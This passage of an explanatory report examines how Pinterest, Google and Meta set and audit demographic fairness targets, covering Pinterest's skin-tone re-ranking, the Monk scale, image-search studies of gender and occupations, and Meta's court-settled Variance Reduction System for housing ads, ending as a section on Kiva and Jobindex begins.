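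For this reason, saying that the results mirror the web is a weak defense. In 2016, a Google Images search for "three black teenagers" led to mugshots, while "three white kids" mostly led to happy children. Google replied that its results were "a reflection of content from across the web". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) grants that the system may only have reflected society, but says the pictures could still influence what people believe.

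### How Pinterest mixes skin tones

People use Pinterest to search for and save pictures, called Pins, for ideas about things like clothes, makeup and homes. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company began to mix skin tones in its fashion and beauty results. Its five authors, who all worked at Pinterest, knew of no large search or recommendation system that had done this before.

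A computer-vision model assigns each picture that shows skin to a skin-tone range, one of four in the paper's worked example. The label applies to the picture, and Pinterest does not try to guess its users' ethnicity.

The main measure is Div@k, the share of searches in which the first k pictures with visible skin include at least one from every skin tone range. This requirement is much looser than LinkedIn's. Ten pictures meet it if seven are from the lightest range and one is from each of the other three, although each of those three would have a skew of −0.92 against a target of equal shares.

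The first re-ranking method Pinterest tried, round-robin, is stricter than the measure. It sorts the pictures into one list per range and takes the best remaining picture from each list in turn, so every range gets a quarter of the places as long as no list runs out. In practice that is a target of equal shares, but Silva and colleagues do not argue for it over other baselines. They mention comparing results with a "target distribution", which could be equal shares, without stating which distribution Pinterest uses.

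Round-robin ignores how much relevance it gives up, apart from an optional minimum score. Pinterest later replaced it in several places with a determinantal point process, or DPP, a model that rewards a set of pictures for being relevant and for being unlike one another. The value of a set is

2θ × (sum of the relevance scores) + log det(S)

where S is a table of how similar each pair of pictures is, det(S) is its determinant, which shrinks as the pictures become more alike, and θ sets the weight on relevance. The algorithm builds the page one picture at a time, always adding the one that gives the highest value.

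Suppose the page already shows a light-skinned model, and the next candidates are another light-skinned model with a score of 0.9 and a dark-skinned model with a score of 0.8. If similarity is 0.9 within a skin tone range and 0.1 between these two ranges, the diversity term is ln(1 − 0.9²) = −1.66 for the first candidate and ln(1 − 0.1²) = −0.01 for the second. With θ at 5, the light-skinned model adds 9 − 1.66 = 7.34 and the dark-skinned model adds 8 − 0.01 = 7.99, so the dark-skinned model goes next. With θ at 10, the totals are 16.34 and 15.99, so the light-skinned model goes next.

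This method works without a written target share. The mix on the page depends on the weight θ, the similarity table and the scores. Silva and colleagues suggest tuning θ on past data or in live experiments. An auditor who asked Pinterest for its target might therefore get a weight instead of a percentage.

Pinterest also changed which pictures reach the ranking stage, because re-ranking can't add pictures from a range that the search didn't retrieve. One method fetches up to twice as many candidates as needed and picks from each range in turn. Another reserves a bucket for each range, and a third requires a minimum percentage of candidates from particular ranges. Pinterest's engineers thus changed the retrieved pool so that they could reach their goal, whereas LinkedIn based its target on the pool.

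### What the live tests showed

Pinterest tested the system on search, on "Related Products" (recommendations of items similar to one the user has selected) and on the first home feed a new user sees. Each test compared users who got the mixed results with users who did not.

| Where Pinterest tested round-robin | When | k | Rise in Div@k | Highest possible starting level | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
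| Search | October 2020 | 10 | 250% | 29% | Rose |
| Related Products | September–November 2020 | 10 | 270% | 27% | No clear change |
| New-user home feed | September 2021 | 6 | 650% | 13% | No clear change |

The paper gives only relative changes, but Div@k cannot exceed 100 percent, which limits how high the starting score can have been. A score that rose by 250 percent was multiplied by 3.5, so at most 29 percent of searches can have shown every skin tone range beforehand. A score that low could occur even if the ranking model did not favor light skin. If 60 percent of the relevant pictures were in one range and 25, 10 and 5 percent in the others, ten pictures drawn at random would include all four ranges only about 23 percent of the time.

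The score also depends heavily on k, the number of pictures counted. On Related Products, counting six pictures instead of ten would have lowered the score by 45 percent, and counting fifteen would have raised it by 28 percent. Silva and colleagues chose ten partly because many users never see more than that. They also warn against comparing the three parts of the site.

When DPP replaced round-robin on Related Products in 2022, diversity fell slightly, the share of users who bought something rose by 1.3 percent, and clicks and saves rose by more than 5 percent. Pinterest kept DPP, which was a reasonable business decision, but it shows that shopping data influenced how often each skin tone appeared. The stated purpose was for people to feel represented, which clicks and purchases don't directly measure.

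### Who chose the four ranges

The demand for representation came from Pinterest's users. The company introduced a filter for beauty searches in 2018 because, Netimperative reported, nearly 60 percent of the top 100 skin-related search terms in the previous year had named a tone, such as "dark skin" or "pale skin". In a 2020 company blog post, *Powering Inclusive Search & Recommendations with Our New Visual Skin Tone Model*, Fawaz, Juneja and Xue say that feeling represented was a top request from users.

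Pinterest chose the skin tone ranges. It developed the filter with ModiFace, a beauty technology company, and displayed the tones in quadrants so that users could see which tones it had grouped, according to VentureBeat's *Pinterest can now filter beauty tips results by skin tone*. A Pinterest spokesperson quoted in Glossy's *Pinterest is using AI to filter beauty searches by skin tone* said that the company had incorporated feedback from a test period and would add more ranges, but there were still four two years later.

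By then Pinterest had rebuilt the model that sorts pictures into skin tone ranges. One version scored the dominant skin color in a picture, and the engineers tuned the cut-offs to reduce differences in accuracy between ranges. The next version learned from tens of thousands of pictures, labeled under guidelines that the engineers wrote with the company's designers. Fawaz and colleagues report about ten times higher recall on darker skin, meaning that the model found far more of the pictures that belonged in those ranges. They say a "diverse set of internal participants" reviewed the results before launch, and Silva and colleagues describe a similar internal review of results that mix skin tones. Neither team names a community group that helped set the boundaries between ranges.

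Pinterest named outside advisers when it extended the system to body type in September 2023. Pinterest (2023) lists the National Association to Advance Fat Acceptance, the model Tess Holliday and three creators who use the site, and calls their feedback "invaluable". The announcement does not give the body-type categories or any decision the advisers changed, so an outsider cannot tell how much say they had.

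### Filters and defaults

A user who picks one of the four palettes changes only their own results, while the mixing that Silva and colleagues describe applies to everyone who makes a fashion or beauty search. They mention user control over the amount of mixing as a longer-term possibility. They did not apply the mixing to the ordinary home feed, reasoning that people may expect it to follow their own interests.

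For someone looking for makeup that suits their skin, a filter works better than a mixed page, where perhaps a quarter of the pictures are relevant to them. But that person has to know about the filter and use it, while people whose skin tone already dominates the results do not. Holliday made this point in the body-type announcement, praising representation that does not require users to add size or shape words to their searches. Filters also do little to change what viewers believe, because someone who assumes that all brides are thin and white has no reason to use them.

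Pinterest now offers both a filter and default mixing for body type. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest rolls out AI body type filter to improve search inclusivity* describes the filter, which covers women's fashion and wedding ideas. Pinterest's *Inclusion and representation*, an undated page for creators, describes default mixing by skin tone and body type as current practice. It also reports that over 5 billion pictures have been sorted by body type, up from 3.5 billion in 2023. The skin-tone test results in the 2023 paper end in March of that year.

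An outsider could check some of this without Pinterest's help, because anyone with an account can see the pictures. They could run a hundred fashion searches and count how many results pages show all four skin tone ranges. But they would have to guess the cut-offs between ranges and which searches trigger the mixing, and two people may disagree about the skin tone in a photograph.

### The Monk scale and what the public was asked

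Google, which had a similar problem, worked with an outside academic on skin tone categories. Much of the industry had been using the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist created in 1975 to classify how skin responds to sunlight. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the scale began with four types and that the two darkest were added later.

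Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies how skin tone affects people's lives, began developing an alternative in 2019. Fieldwork in the United States and Brazil guided his choice of colors, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022). He settled on ten shades because more would have made pictures harder to label. He picked them using Photoshop and other digital tools, according to BusinessWorld's *Google unveils new 10-shade skin tone scale to test AI for bias*. Google released the Monk Skin Tone Scale in May 2022 for anyone to use.

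The public was first consulted after Monk's scale had been created. In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, Monk and Eyee (2024) surveyed 2,214 people in the United States about three scales: Fitzpatrick's six types, Monk's ten shades and the 40 shades of Rihanna's Fenty Beauty makeup line. Respondents, especially women, people of color and people with darker skin, found Fitzpatrick less inclusive than the other two. They felt about as well represented by Monk's ten shades as by Fenty's 40.

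This is more public input than Pinterest has described for its ranges, and the result usefully suggests that ten categories can be enough. But the consultation was limited. Respondents compared finished scales and did not choose the shades. Monk was testing his own scale, and his co-author was a product manager at Google. Everyone surveyed lived in the United States, although Google's products are global. The team said in Google's *A closer look at the research* that it planned to take the scale to more countries and use what it learned in future versions.

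People read the Monk scale differently. Schumann and colleagues had five photographers in India and five in the United States label the same pictures. The two groups differed significantly on three pictures, and in the clearest cases the Indian photographers chose lighter shades. With so few people and so many comparisons, that could be chance, but a larger study with trained annotators in five regions also found systematic differences. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), participants rated their own skin, and researchers measured it with an instrument. White participants rated themselves lighter than did Black participants whose skin measured the same, and the gap was larger on the Monk scale than on the two others tested. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators chose the same Monk shade 38.8 percent of the time and were within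 one shade 88 percent of the time.

An auditor can tolerate errors of one shade when estimating averages, but they matter more for a rule like Pinterest's, where a single picture near a boundary can decide whether a page passes. Finer categories would make this problem worse, because with ten shades, a page of ten pictures would pass only if every picture showed a different shade.

Google uses the scale in both ways that Pinterest uses its ranges. People searching for makeup looks can filter by skin tone, and in 2022 Google said it would also use the scale to detect and rank images so that results covered a broader range of skin tones. The scale is also used outside search. *Lives saved by sociologist's fix for skin tone bias*, a May 2026 Harvard article by Simon, describes its use in making medical devices more accurate for patients with dark skin.

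### Studies of occupations and the baselines they use

Most research on image search concerns gender and jobs, where labor statistics already provide a baseline. In 2015 Kay, Matuszek and Munson compared Google's pictures for 45 occupations with the American workforce. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) reports that women appeared in 11 percent of the top 100 pictures for "CEO" but were 27 percent of chief executives, and appeared in 25 percent of the pictures of authors but were 56 percent of authors. Seeing skewed results also shifted people's perceptions by about 7 percent, at least in the short term. *Perceptions in Pixels* recounts that users rated pictures that matched the stereotype as more professional. A ranking system that learns from clicks may therefore learn the stereotype too.

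*Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) compared pictures with both the workforce and equal shares. Against the workforce, the skew for women was −0.90 for CEOs and −0.81 for authors. Against equal shares, it was −1.51 for CEOs and −0.69 for authors. Equal shares are therefore the more demanding baseline for CEOs but not for authors.

Pew Research Center (2018) used machine vision to extend the comparison to more than 100 occupations. Valley News reported that in 57 percent of those occupations, the pictures made the job look more male than it was. In 2021, Metaxa and colleagues also examined race. According to *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024), they found that women and people of color were underrepresented and that the pictures affected what participants thought the real workforce looked like.

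For *Online images amplify gender bias*, the largest study of gender in image search results, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles and hired 6,392 people to label the faces. Across the 685 occupations they could match to labor statistics, women averaged 42.5 percent of the faces and 46 percent of the workers (converted from the study's scale). Matching the workforce would mean raising women's average share of the faces by 3.5 percentage points, and reaching equality would mean raising it by 7.5. But these averages hide errors in both directions, because the images also showed female-typed roles as more female than news text did.

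In their experiment with 423 Americans, one group searched for pictures of occupations, another searched for text about them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 to 1. The picture group's associations were stronger than either other group's by 0.06, a small but statistically clear difference.

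The study by Guilbeault and colleagues is good evidence that pictures affect beliefs, but it doesn't show which target is best. It compared pictures with text, and didn't test a page that matches the workforce against one split equally between men and women. If people use search results to learn who does a job, a page that matches the workforce will inform them better, and an equal one may mislead them. If the aim is for a girl to see that she could become an engineer, matching the workforce matters less. The images also date from August 2020, before Google adopted the Monk scale, so they are a poor guide to Google's results today.

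Newer studies show that a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published in Nature in 2025, covered 1.4 million images and videos. Women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles, according to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*, and this could be true even on a page with equal numbers of women and men. In a second experiment, with 459 people, searching for pictures of occupations strengthened age-related gender bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences.

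*Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) studied the 2023 Swiss federal elections, an unusual case because the candidates formed a definite pool. Women made up about 39 percent of the people shown in Google's image results. Their share of the pictures correlated only weakly (0.12) with their share of the official candidate lists. Even searches specifically for women candidates showed as many men as women.

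Researchers have started to apply the same baselines to image generators. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two of them with Finnish labor statistics. Women appeared in 53 percent of Ideogram's pictures overall, and their share fell within the real range in each of five groups of occupations. Because that share was 98 percent in the most female-dominated occupations and 8 percent in the most male-dominated, Ideogram passes when compared with the workforce but would fail badly if the target were equal shares in each job. DALL·E 3 failed both tests, with women in only 3 percent of its pictures of gender-balanced occupations.

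*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (October 2026) reported that the image generator Midjourney depicted a woman for 11 of 67 occupations when prompted with only the occupation's name. Women mostly do the work in seven of those 11 occupations, and they are 47 percent of American workers overall. A generator that always drew the majority sex would match most workers in each occupation but never depict the other sex. One picture of one person cannot match a 30 percent target, so an auditor would have to repeat each prompt many times and count the results.

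## Meta's housing ads, where a court settlement fixed the target

LinkedIn and Pinterest chose their own targets, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, negotiated one with the United States government to end a lawsuit over housing discrimination. In June 2022, a federal court made the settlement binding for four years. The target covers who sees a housing ad. The target, the formula behind it and a reviewer's results are public.

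### From targeting to delivery

The Fair Housing Act prohibits housing discrimination by race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. Two steps determine who sees a housing ad on Facebook. In the first, targeting, the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see the ad, for instance by location or interests. In the second, delivery, Meta's software selects which of those people see it, based largely on who it predicts will respond.

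The first public complaints were about targeting. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing marketers exclude African Americans and others from seeing their ads. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued, and settled with the company in March 2019. Facebook then stopped offering housing advertisers targeting options that describe protected groups, and opened a library where anyone can search current housing ads. The library helps people who aren't shown the ads by the delivery system, but, like Pinterest's skin-tone filter, only if they know about it and use it.

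The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had filed its own complaint, which also covered ad delivery, in August 2018, and it charged Meta in March 2019. Meta chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so the case passed to the Justice Department. The two sides postponed the deadline for a lawsuit while they negotiated, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). The Justice Department filed its lawsuit and the settlement together on June 21, 2022, and the court approved the settlement six days later. Meta denied any wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether its delivery system broke the law.

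The Justice Department had alleged that Meta deliberately classified users by protected characteristics and built algorithms that relied on them (disparate treatment), and that the algorithms affected groups differently, whatever Meta intended (disparate impact). Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found users who resembled their existing customers, and it agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to even out ad delivery.

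### How the settlement measures an audience

The baseline is the ad's eligible audience: everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. The settlement counts impressions, meaning single displays of an ad, so a person who sees many ads has more weight in the baseline than one who sees few. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the formulas. For each group g:

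eligible ratio = (impressions of all ads shown to eligible members of g in 30 days) ÷ (impressions of all ads shown to the whole eligible audience in 30 days)

delivery ratio = (impressions of this ad shown to members of g) ÷ (all impressions of this ad)

The variance of the ad adds up the gaps between the two ratios across all groups and halves the total:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

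Suppose men and women each account for 50 percent of the eligible impressions, but 40 percent of the ad's impressions go to men and 60 percent to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 percent. That is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. (This is not the variance of ordinary statistics, which averages squared differences.)

Weighting by impressions can change the baseline a lot. If an eligible audience has equal numbers of women and men, but each woman sees 60 ads a month and each man sees 40, the eligible ratio is 60 percent women. An ad that divided its impressions equally between women and men would have a variance of 10 percent.

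Like LinkedIn's retrieved pool, this baseline accepts whatever audience the previous step produced. This is reasonable because the government wanted to remove the disparities that Meta's own delivery software added. But an ad aimed at a mostly White area could have zero variance and still have hardly any Black viewers.

The formula also protects small groups less than large ones. Suppose Black users account for 12 percent of eligible impressions but 2 percent of the ad's impressions, and the other ten points go to White users. The variance is 10 percent, the same as in the example with men and women. But the ad gets only one-sixth of its expected impressions among Black users, a skew of −1.79, compared with −0.22 for men in that example.

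Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race by BISG, with the usual 50 percent threshold. The four race categories are African American, Hispanic, White and everyone else. Asian and Native American users both fall into the last category, so moving impressions from Asian to Native American users would leave the variance unchanged.

### The percentages and who agreed them

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below 5 or 10 percent over a four-month period, so individual ads may exceed those limits. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions do not count. The targets rose in stages, with the final ones due by the end of 2023. The table shows the first and final targets, with results from the first and fifth reports by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

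| Ads counted | Variance limit | First target | Result, Jan.–Apr. 2023 | Final target | Result, May–Aug. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300+ impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| 300+ impressions | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| 300+ impressions | Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| 300+ impressions | Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
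| 1,000+ impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 1,000+ impressions | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000+ impressions | Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 1,000+ impressions | Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta had to keep the variance by estimated race to at most 10 percent for 81.0 percent of ads with 1,000 or more impressions. The other 19 percent could exceed that limit by any amount.

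Meta and the Justice Department negotiated these percentages between themselves. The June 2022 settlement fixed the baseline but left open how close Meta had to come to it. The two sides were to meet monthly until December, with Meta reporting on its tests and working toward proposed targets. If they failed to agree, the settlement would lapse and the department would resume its lawsuit. That gave the department some leverage, but Meta had the test data. The targets are not round numbers, which suggests they came from what the system could achieve in testing rather than from a view of how much disparity is acceptable.

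The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the system would substantially reduce the variances, but it did not explain why it accepted 81.0 percent for race when it required 91.7 percent for sex. The court had already found the settlement "fair, reasonable, and in the public interest" without seeing the percentages, and the settlement only required the parties to notify the court that they had agreed.

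Home seekers, fair-housing groups and advertisers took no part in these talks. In June 2022 Meta described the change as partly a response to "feedback" from civil rights groups, policymakers and regulators (quoted in RISMedia's *DOJ Reaches Settlement With Facebook Parent Over Alleged Fair Housing Violation*, 2022). In January 2023 Austin, then Meta's vice president for civil rights, credited "more than a year of collaboration with the DOJ" (*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, 2023). Civil rights groups had helped draw attention to the problem and had negotiated the earlier limits on targeting, but they were not parties to the agreement on delivery.

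### How the system changes bids

Each time Meta has space to show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana and colleagues give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The VRS multiplies the bid by another number, which can be above or below one.

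Suppose a housing ad has a bid of $10, an estimated action rate of 2 percent and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses to an ad worth 0.27. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total value rises to 0.29 and the housing ad wins. If it multiplies the bid by 0.8, the total value falls to 0.21. The system gradually changes the makeup of the audience by raising bids for some people and lowering them for others.

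Meta does not give the VRS the race or sex of the person who might see the ad. The system receives a list of numbers that summarizes the person, along with the latest measurement of the ad's variance, and it has learned from past campaigns whether a higher or lower bid is likely to reduce the variance. Meta can therefore enforce a target without keeping a racial label for each user, which LinkedIn's kind of re-ranking would require. But the method works only if the summary contains information that correlates with race and sex, so it limits what Meta stores without preventing the model from picking up those correlations.

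The adjustment also starts late, because the system has to show the ad to enough people before it can measure the audience. In the tests by Imana and colleagues, it took effect after a few hours. Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta bid for them, and Meta does not report the individual bids or how much the VRS changed them.

### What Guidehouse could verify

The settlement called for an independent reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness whom neither side had hired for the case. Meta proposed Guidehouse, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the fees. The review was therefore a commissioned audit, but the government could reject the reviewer and the court could settle disputes about access to data.

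Every four months Meta gave Guidehouse a file with one entry for each housing ad that had at least 300 impressions. Each entry listed the baseline impressions by group, the ad's own impressions by group and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and the coverage. Its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in both *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and the 2024 report of the same name. The match rules out arithmetic mistakes but is little evidence that Meta counted the impressions correctly, because both calculations started from Meta's totals.

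Guidehouse also wanted to test the earlier steps but had no data on individual users, so it invented a set of users and ads and compared Meta's processing of them with its own. The main difference was the random noise that Meta adds to its racial counts to protect privacy. In the 2023 test, noise raised the average variance from 5.0 to 6.7 percent. Coverage fell from 54.2 to 32.9 percent at the 5 percent limit, and from 96.0 to 85.3 percent at the 10 percent limit. On average, noise made Meta's compliance look worse than it was. Meta ran its own tests on real housing ads and reported the same pattern.

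For a single ad, the noise could be very large. When Meta processed the same invented data 30 times, one ad's variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent. Imana and colleagues worry that Meta could blame noise for any discrepancy an outsider found. They also write that Meta has not told the public or the reviewer how much noise it adds. They may be wrong about the reviewer, since Guidehouse notes that the January 2023 agreement on the targets defines the noise settings.

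By 2024 Guidehouse had found two situations in which noise could instead make coverage look better. One is when more ads lie just above a variance limit than just below it, which was not the case in that period. The other is when many ads have few impressions, because Meta does not let a noisy count fall below zero. Guidehouse accepted both this rule and the 50 percent threshold for assigning race as standard practice, although its tests showed that the threshold affected the results.

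Guidehouse checked whether missing data could have changed the outcome. Meta estimates the baseline from a sample of about 6,000 eligible users, but some samples were much smaller. It also leaves out some impressions, such as those shown to people whose sex or location it does not know. Meta had passed by between 3.4 and 8.0 percentage points, and Guidehouse calculated that the largest combined effect of these gaps was smaller than that margin.

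Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer, Guidehouse, ran no test ads, received no information on costs and had no privileged access to Meta's internal data. The Justice Department's settlement did let Guidehouse request any information it thought necessary and go to court if Meta refused, but only to verify the agreed targets. Guidehouse's job did not include assessing whether those targets were the right ones or whether housing ads reached more people as a result.

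### The test from outside

Imana and colleagues, from Princeton and the University of Southern California, ran the first fully independent test of the VRS. They bought ads as any customer could. In each experiment, they ran two copies of the same ad. They labeled one as a housing ad, which they inferred would turn on the VRS, and left the other unlabeled.

None of the ads was for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads and may reject unlabeled ones. The team used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They expected the hair ad to reach mostly Black women and the golf ad mostly White men. They had 36 pairs, from six ads with three audiences each and separate tests for race and sex. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and the ads averaged about 1,500 impressions.

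Meta gives advertisers counts of an ad's viewers by sex and media market, but not by race. The team therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to upload lists with only Black voters from some parts of the state and only White voters from others. The area where an ad was seen then revealed the viewer's race.

In all 18 pairs, the variance by race was above 10 percent without the VRS and below 10 percent with it. In 15 pairs, it fell below 5 percent. The VRS had much less effect on variance by sex, because that was already below 5 percent without the VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs, or 83 percent. The final target for ads of this size was 84.5 percent. If ordinary housing ads behave in the same way, Meta had to do little to meet the target for sex.

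The weakest part of the test is its baseline. The team could not see the eligible ratio, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery of the ads with the VRS on. Those ads therefore look close to the baseline partly because they were used to calculate it. But a separate check supports the estimate. Of the people on the team's lists whom Meta had matched to accounts, 43 percent were Black and 57 percent White, compared with 42 and 58 percent in the estimate. This makes the result for race convincing, at least for these ads.

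But the ads with the VRS reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02 percent more. These are largely the same finding, because with a fixed budget, reaching 9.82 percent fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11 percent. The two copies of each ad ran on different audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Different competition from other advertisers could explain some of the gap in any one pair, though it is less likely to explain the average over 36 pairs.

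In October 2023 Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads in the United States. Imana and colleagues tested this by running the hair ad under different labels, with three audiences for each label. With a housing label, the ad went to an audience that was about 43 to 44 percent Black. With a job or credit label, the audience was 55 to 60 percent Black, close to the 60 to 65 percent with no label. The variance for the job and credit labels stayed above the 10 percent limit that applies to most housing ads, though a single ad is weak evidence. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta holds its voluntary version to looser standards, and they call on it to publish its targets for job and credit ads.

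### Three objections to the target itself

Even if Meta meets every target, Imana and colleagues argue, the settlement may not give more people the chance to see a housing ad.

Imana and colleagues object first that the variance measure counts impressions instead of people. Suppose the eligible impressions are split equally between men and women. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero, although 100 men and only one woman have seen it. They would compare the number of people reached in each group. The example is extreme, and they do not show that the VRS repeats ads to the same few people, but no one could detect such repetition from the coverage figures. Meta already reports reach to advertisers, so it could publish reach by sex, and by estimated race with the same privacy protections.

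The second objection is that coverage gives an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could meet the target without correcting its largest ads. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. Exempting a random 19 percent of these ads would exempt about 19 percent of impressions, but exempting the largest 19 percent would exempt 78.9 percent. The 5 percent limit on race allows 39 percent of ads to miss it, and those ads could account for up to 90.3 percent of impressions.

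This is a worst case, and it assumes that housing ads vary in size as political ads do. Guidehouse's results are weak evidence against it, because coverage was higher among ads with over 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300. But an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, so the results do not show the coverage among very large ads. Imana and colleagues recommend setting separate targets for ads of different sizes and having the reviewer check which ads miss the limit. Guidehouse had the number of impressions for every ad, so it could have calculated the share of impressions within the limit without more data from Meta.

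Their third objection is that the settlement has no rule against leveling down, which means making groups equal by taking something from the better-off group without giving it to the other. Suppose an ad reaches 500 White and 300 Black people when the target is equal numbers. A system that cut both figures to 290 would meet the target exactly but leave both groups worse off.

The hair ad shows that reach can fall in practice when the VRS is on. In four of the six pairs, both groups saw the ad less. In a fifth, one group lost more viewers than the other gained. Six pairs with one ad cannot show how often this happens to housing ads, but reach was also lower across all 36 pairs. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that total impressions not fall, or having Meta bear part of the cost.

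The hair ad also raises a question about housing ads that they do not pursue. The VRS treats every departure from the baseline alike, so it reduced the number of Black users who saw an ad that had been reaching them at a high rate. If a housing ad appealed most to Black renters, the system would also shift it toward other people. That fits a target of matching the eligible audience, but it fits less well with the aim of widening opportunities for groups that have historically had fewer of them.

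### Splitting the budget

To test whether the extra cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They divided the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used the VRS, and repeated this 36 times. In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person.

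So a fairer audience doesn't have to be smaller, and an auditor could check this method just by looking at how the money was divided. Imana and colleagues do not call it a finished solution. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. The equal split also suited the study because the researchers had balanced the lists themselves. For an ordinary ad, Meta would have to divide the money by the eligible ratio to aim for the settlement's target.

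Advertisers could not split a housing ad's budget by sex or race themselves, because Meta does not let them target housing ads by either. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta split it for them, using the inference it already uses for the VRS. But splitting a budget by race would require Meta to sort individual users into racial groups before showing them the ad, whereas the VRS needs only group totals and a model that never receives a racial label. Splitting the budget would therefore be easier to explain than the VRS but more intrusive.

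Imana and colleagues also suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads. That would give the people who see the ads, or don't see them, at least a small say in how delivery works.

### After June 27, 2026

The injunction, the reviews and the court's authority over Meta were set to last four years, until June 27, 2026. Unless the parties obtained an extension, the settlement has not required Meta to meet the targets since then.

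It is not publicly clear whether Meta still runs the VRS. The Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports. Under the settlement's schedule, five more reporting periods ended before the settlement expired. Austin's post was last updated in December 2023.

The limits on targeting are easier to follow. According to Meta's developer page *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, housing advertisers in the United States cannot choose users by sex, narrow the age range or select an area with a radius of less than 15 miles. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, compared the June 28 and August 1, 2026 versions of another Meta page on these ad categories and found no sentences added or removed. But many of these limits date from the 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, and Meta could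 keep all of them even if it switched off the VRS.

If the settlement has lapsed, Meta is now free to choose how strictly to apply the system to housing ads, as it always was for job and credit ads. The test with the hair ad is the best available evidence of how Meta uses that freedom, and in that test the voluntary version of the system changed little.

The federal government is also less likely to step in. In an April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review existing court judgments based on that theory. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau likewise rolled back lending protections. The executive order did not cancel the Meta settlement, which could end early only with the court's approval. The Justice Department had also alleged disparate treatment, which the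 order did not target.

The order matters more once the term ends. The department gave up its claims over Meta's conduct up to June 2022 and promised not to bring a related suit under the Fair Housing Act during the term. If Meta switched the VRS off now, the department could in principle sue over Meta's later conduct. The most natural claim would be disparate impact, because a system that only predicts clicks can reach fewer Black renters without anyone intending it. To prove disparate treatment, the department would probably have to show that Meta's models deliberately used race or sex.

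Private plaintiffs and states were not parties to the settlement and did not give up any claims. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact suits, and an executive order cannot change that. Private plaintiffs and states would have difficulty getting evidence, since nobody outside Meta can see an ad's audience by race and the reviewer's reports may have stopped.

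Researchers could start by repeating the outside test. Meta still requires advertisers to label housing ads, so a researcher can run two copies of a golf ad, one with the label and one without, and compare their audiences. At $20 an ad, all 18 pairs for race would cost $720. If the labeled copies no longer reached audiences closer to the racial mix of eligible users than the unlabeled copies did, Meta would probably have switched the system off or weakened it.

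## Kiva and Jobindex, where staff and job seekers were asked what fair means

LinkedIn, Pinterest and Meta set their targets with little or no documented input from the people who appear in the results or see the ads. Two smaller organizations, Kiva and Jobindex, started by asking people what a fair recommender would do. Kiva is an American nonprofit whose website lets the public lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Jobindex runs Denmark's largest job portal. Both gave researchers access to their staff, and an employee of each co-wrote the resulting papers.

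Both consultations show what people ask for when they aren't given a metric. Neither produced a numerical target, and the answers were far from a rule that an engineer could implement or an outsider could check.

### How Kiva recommends loans

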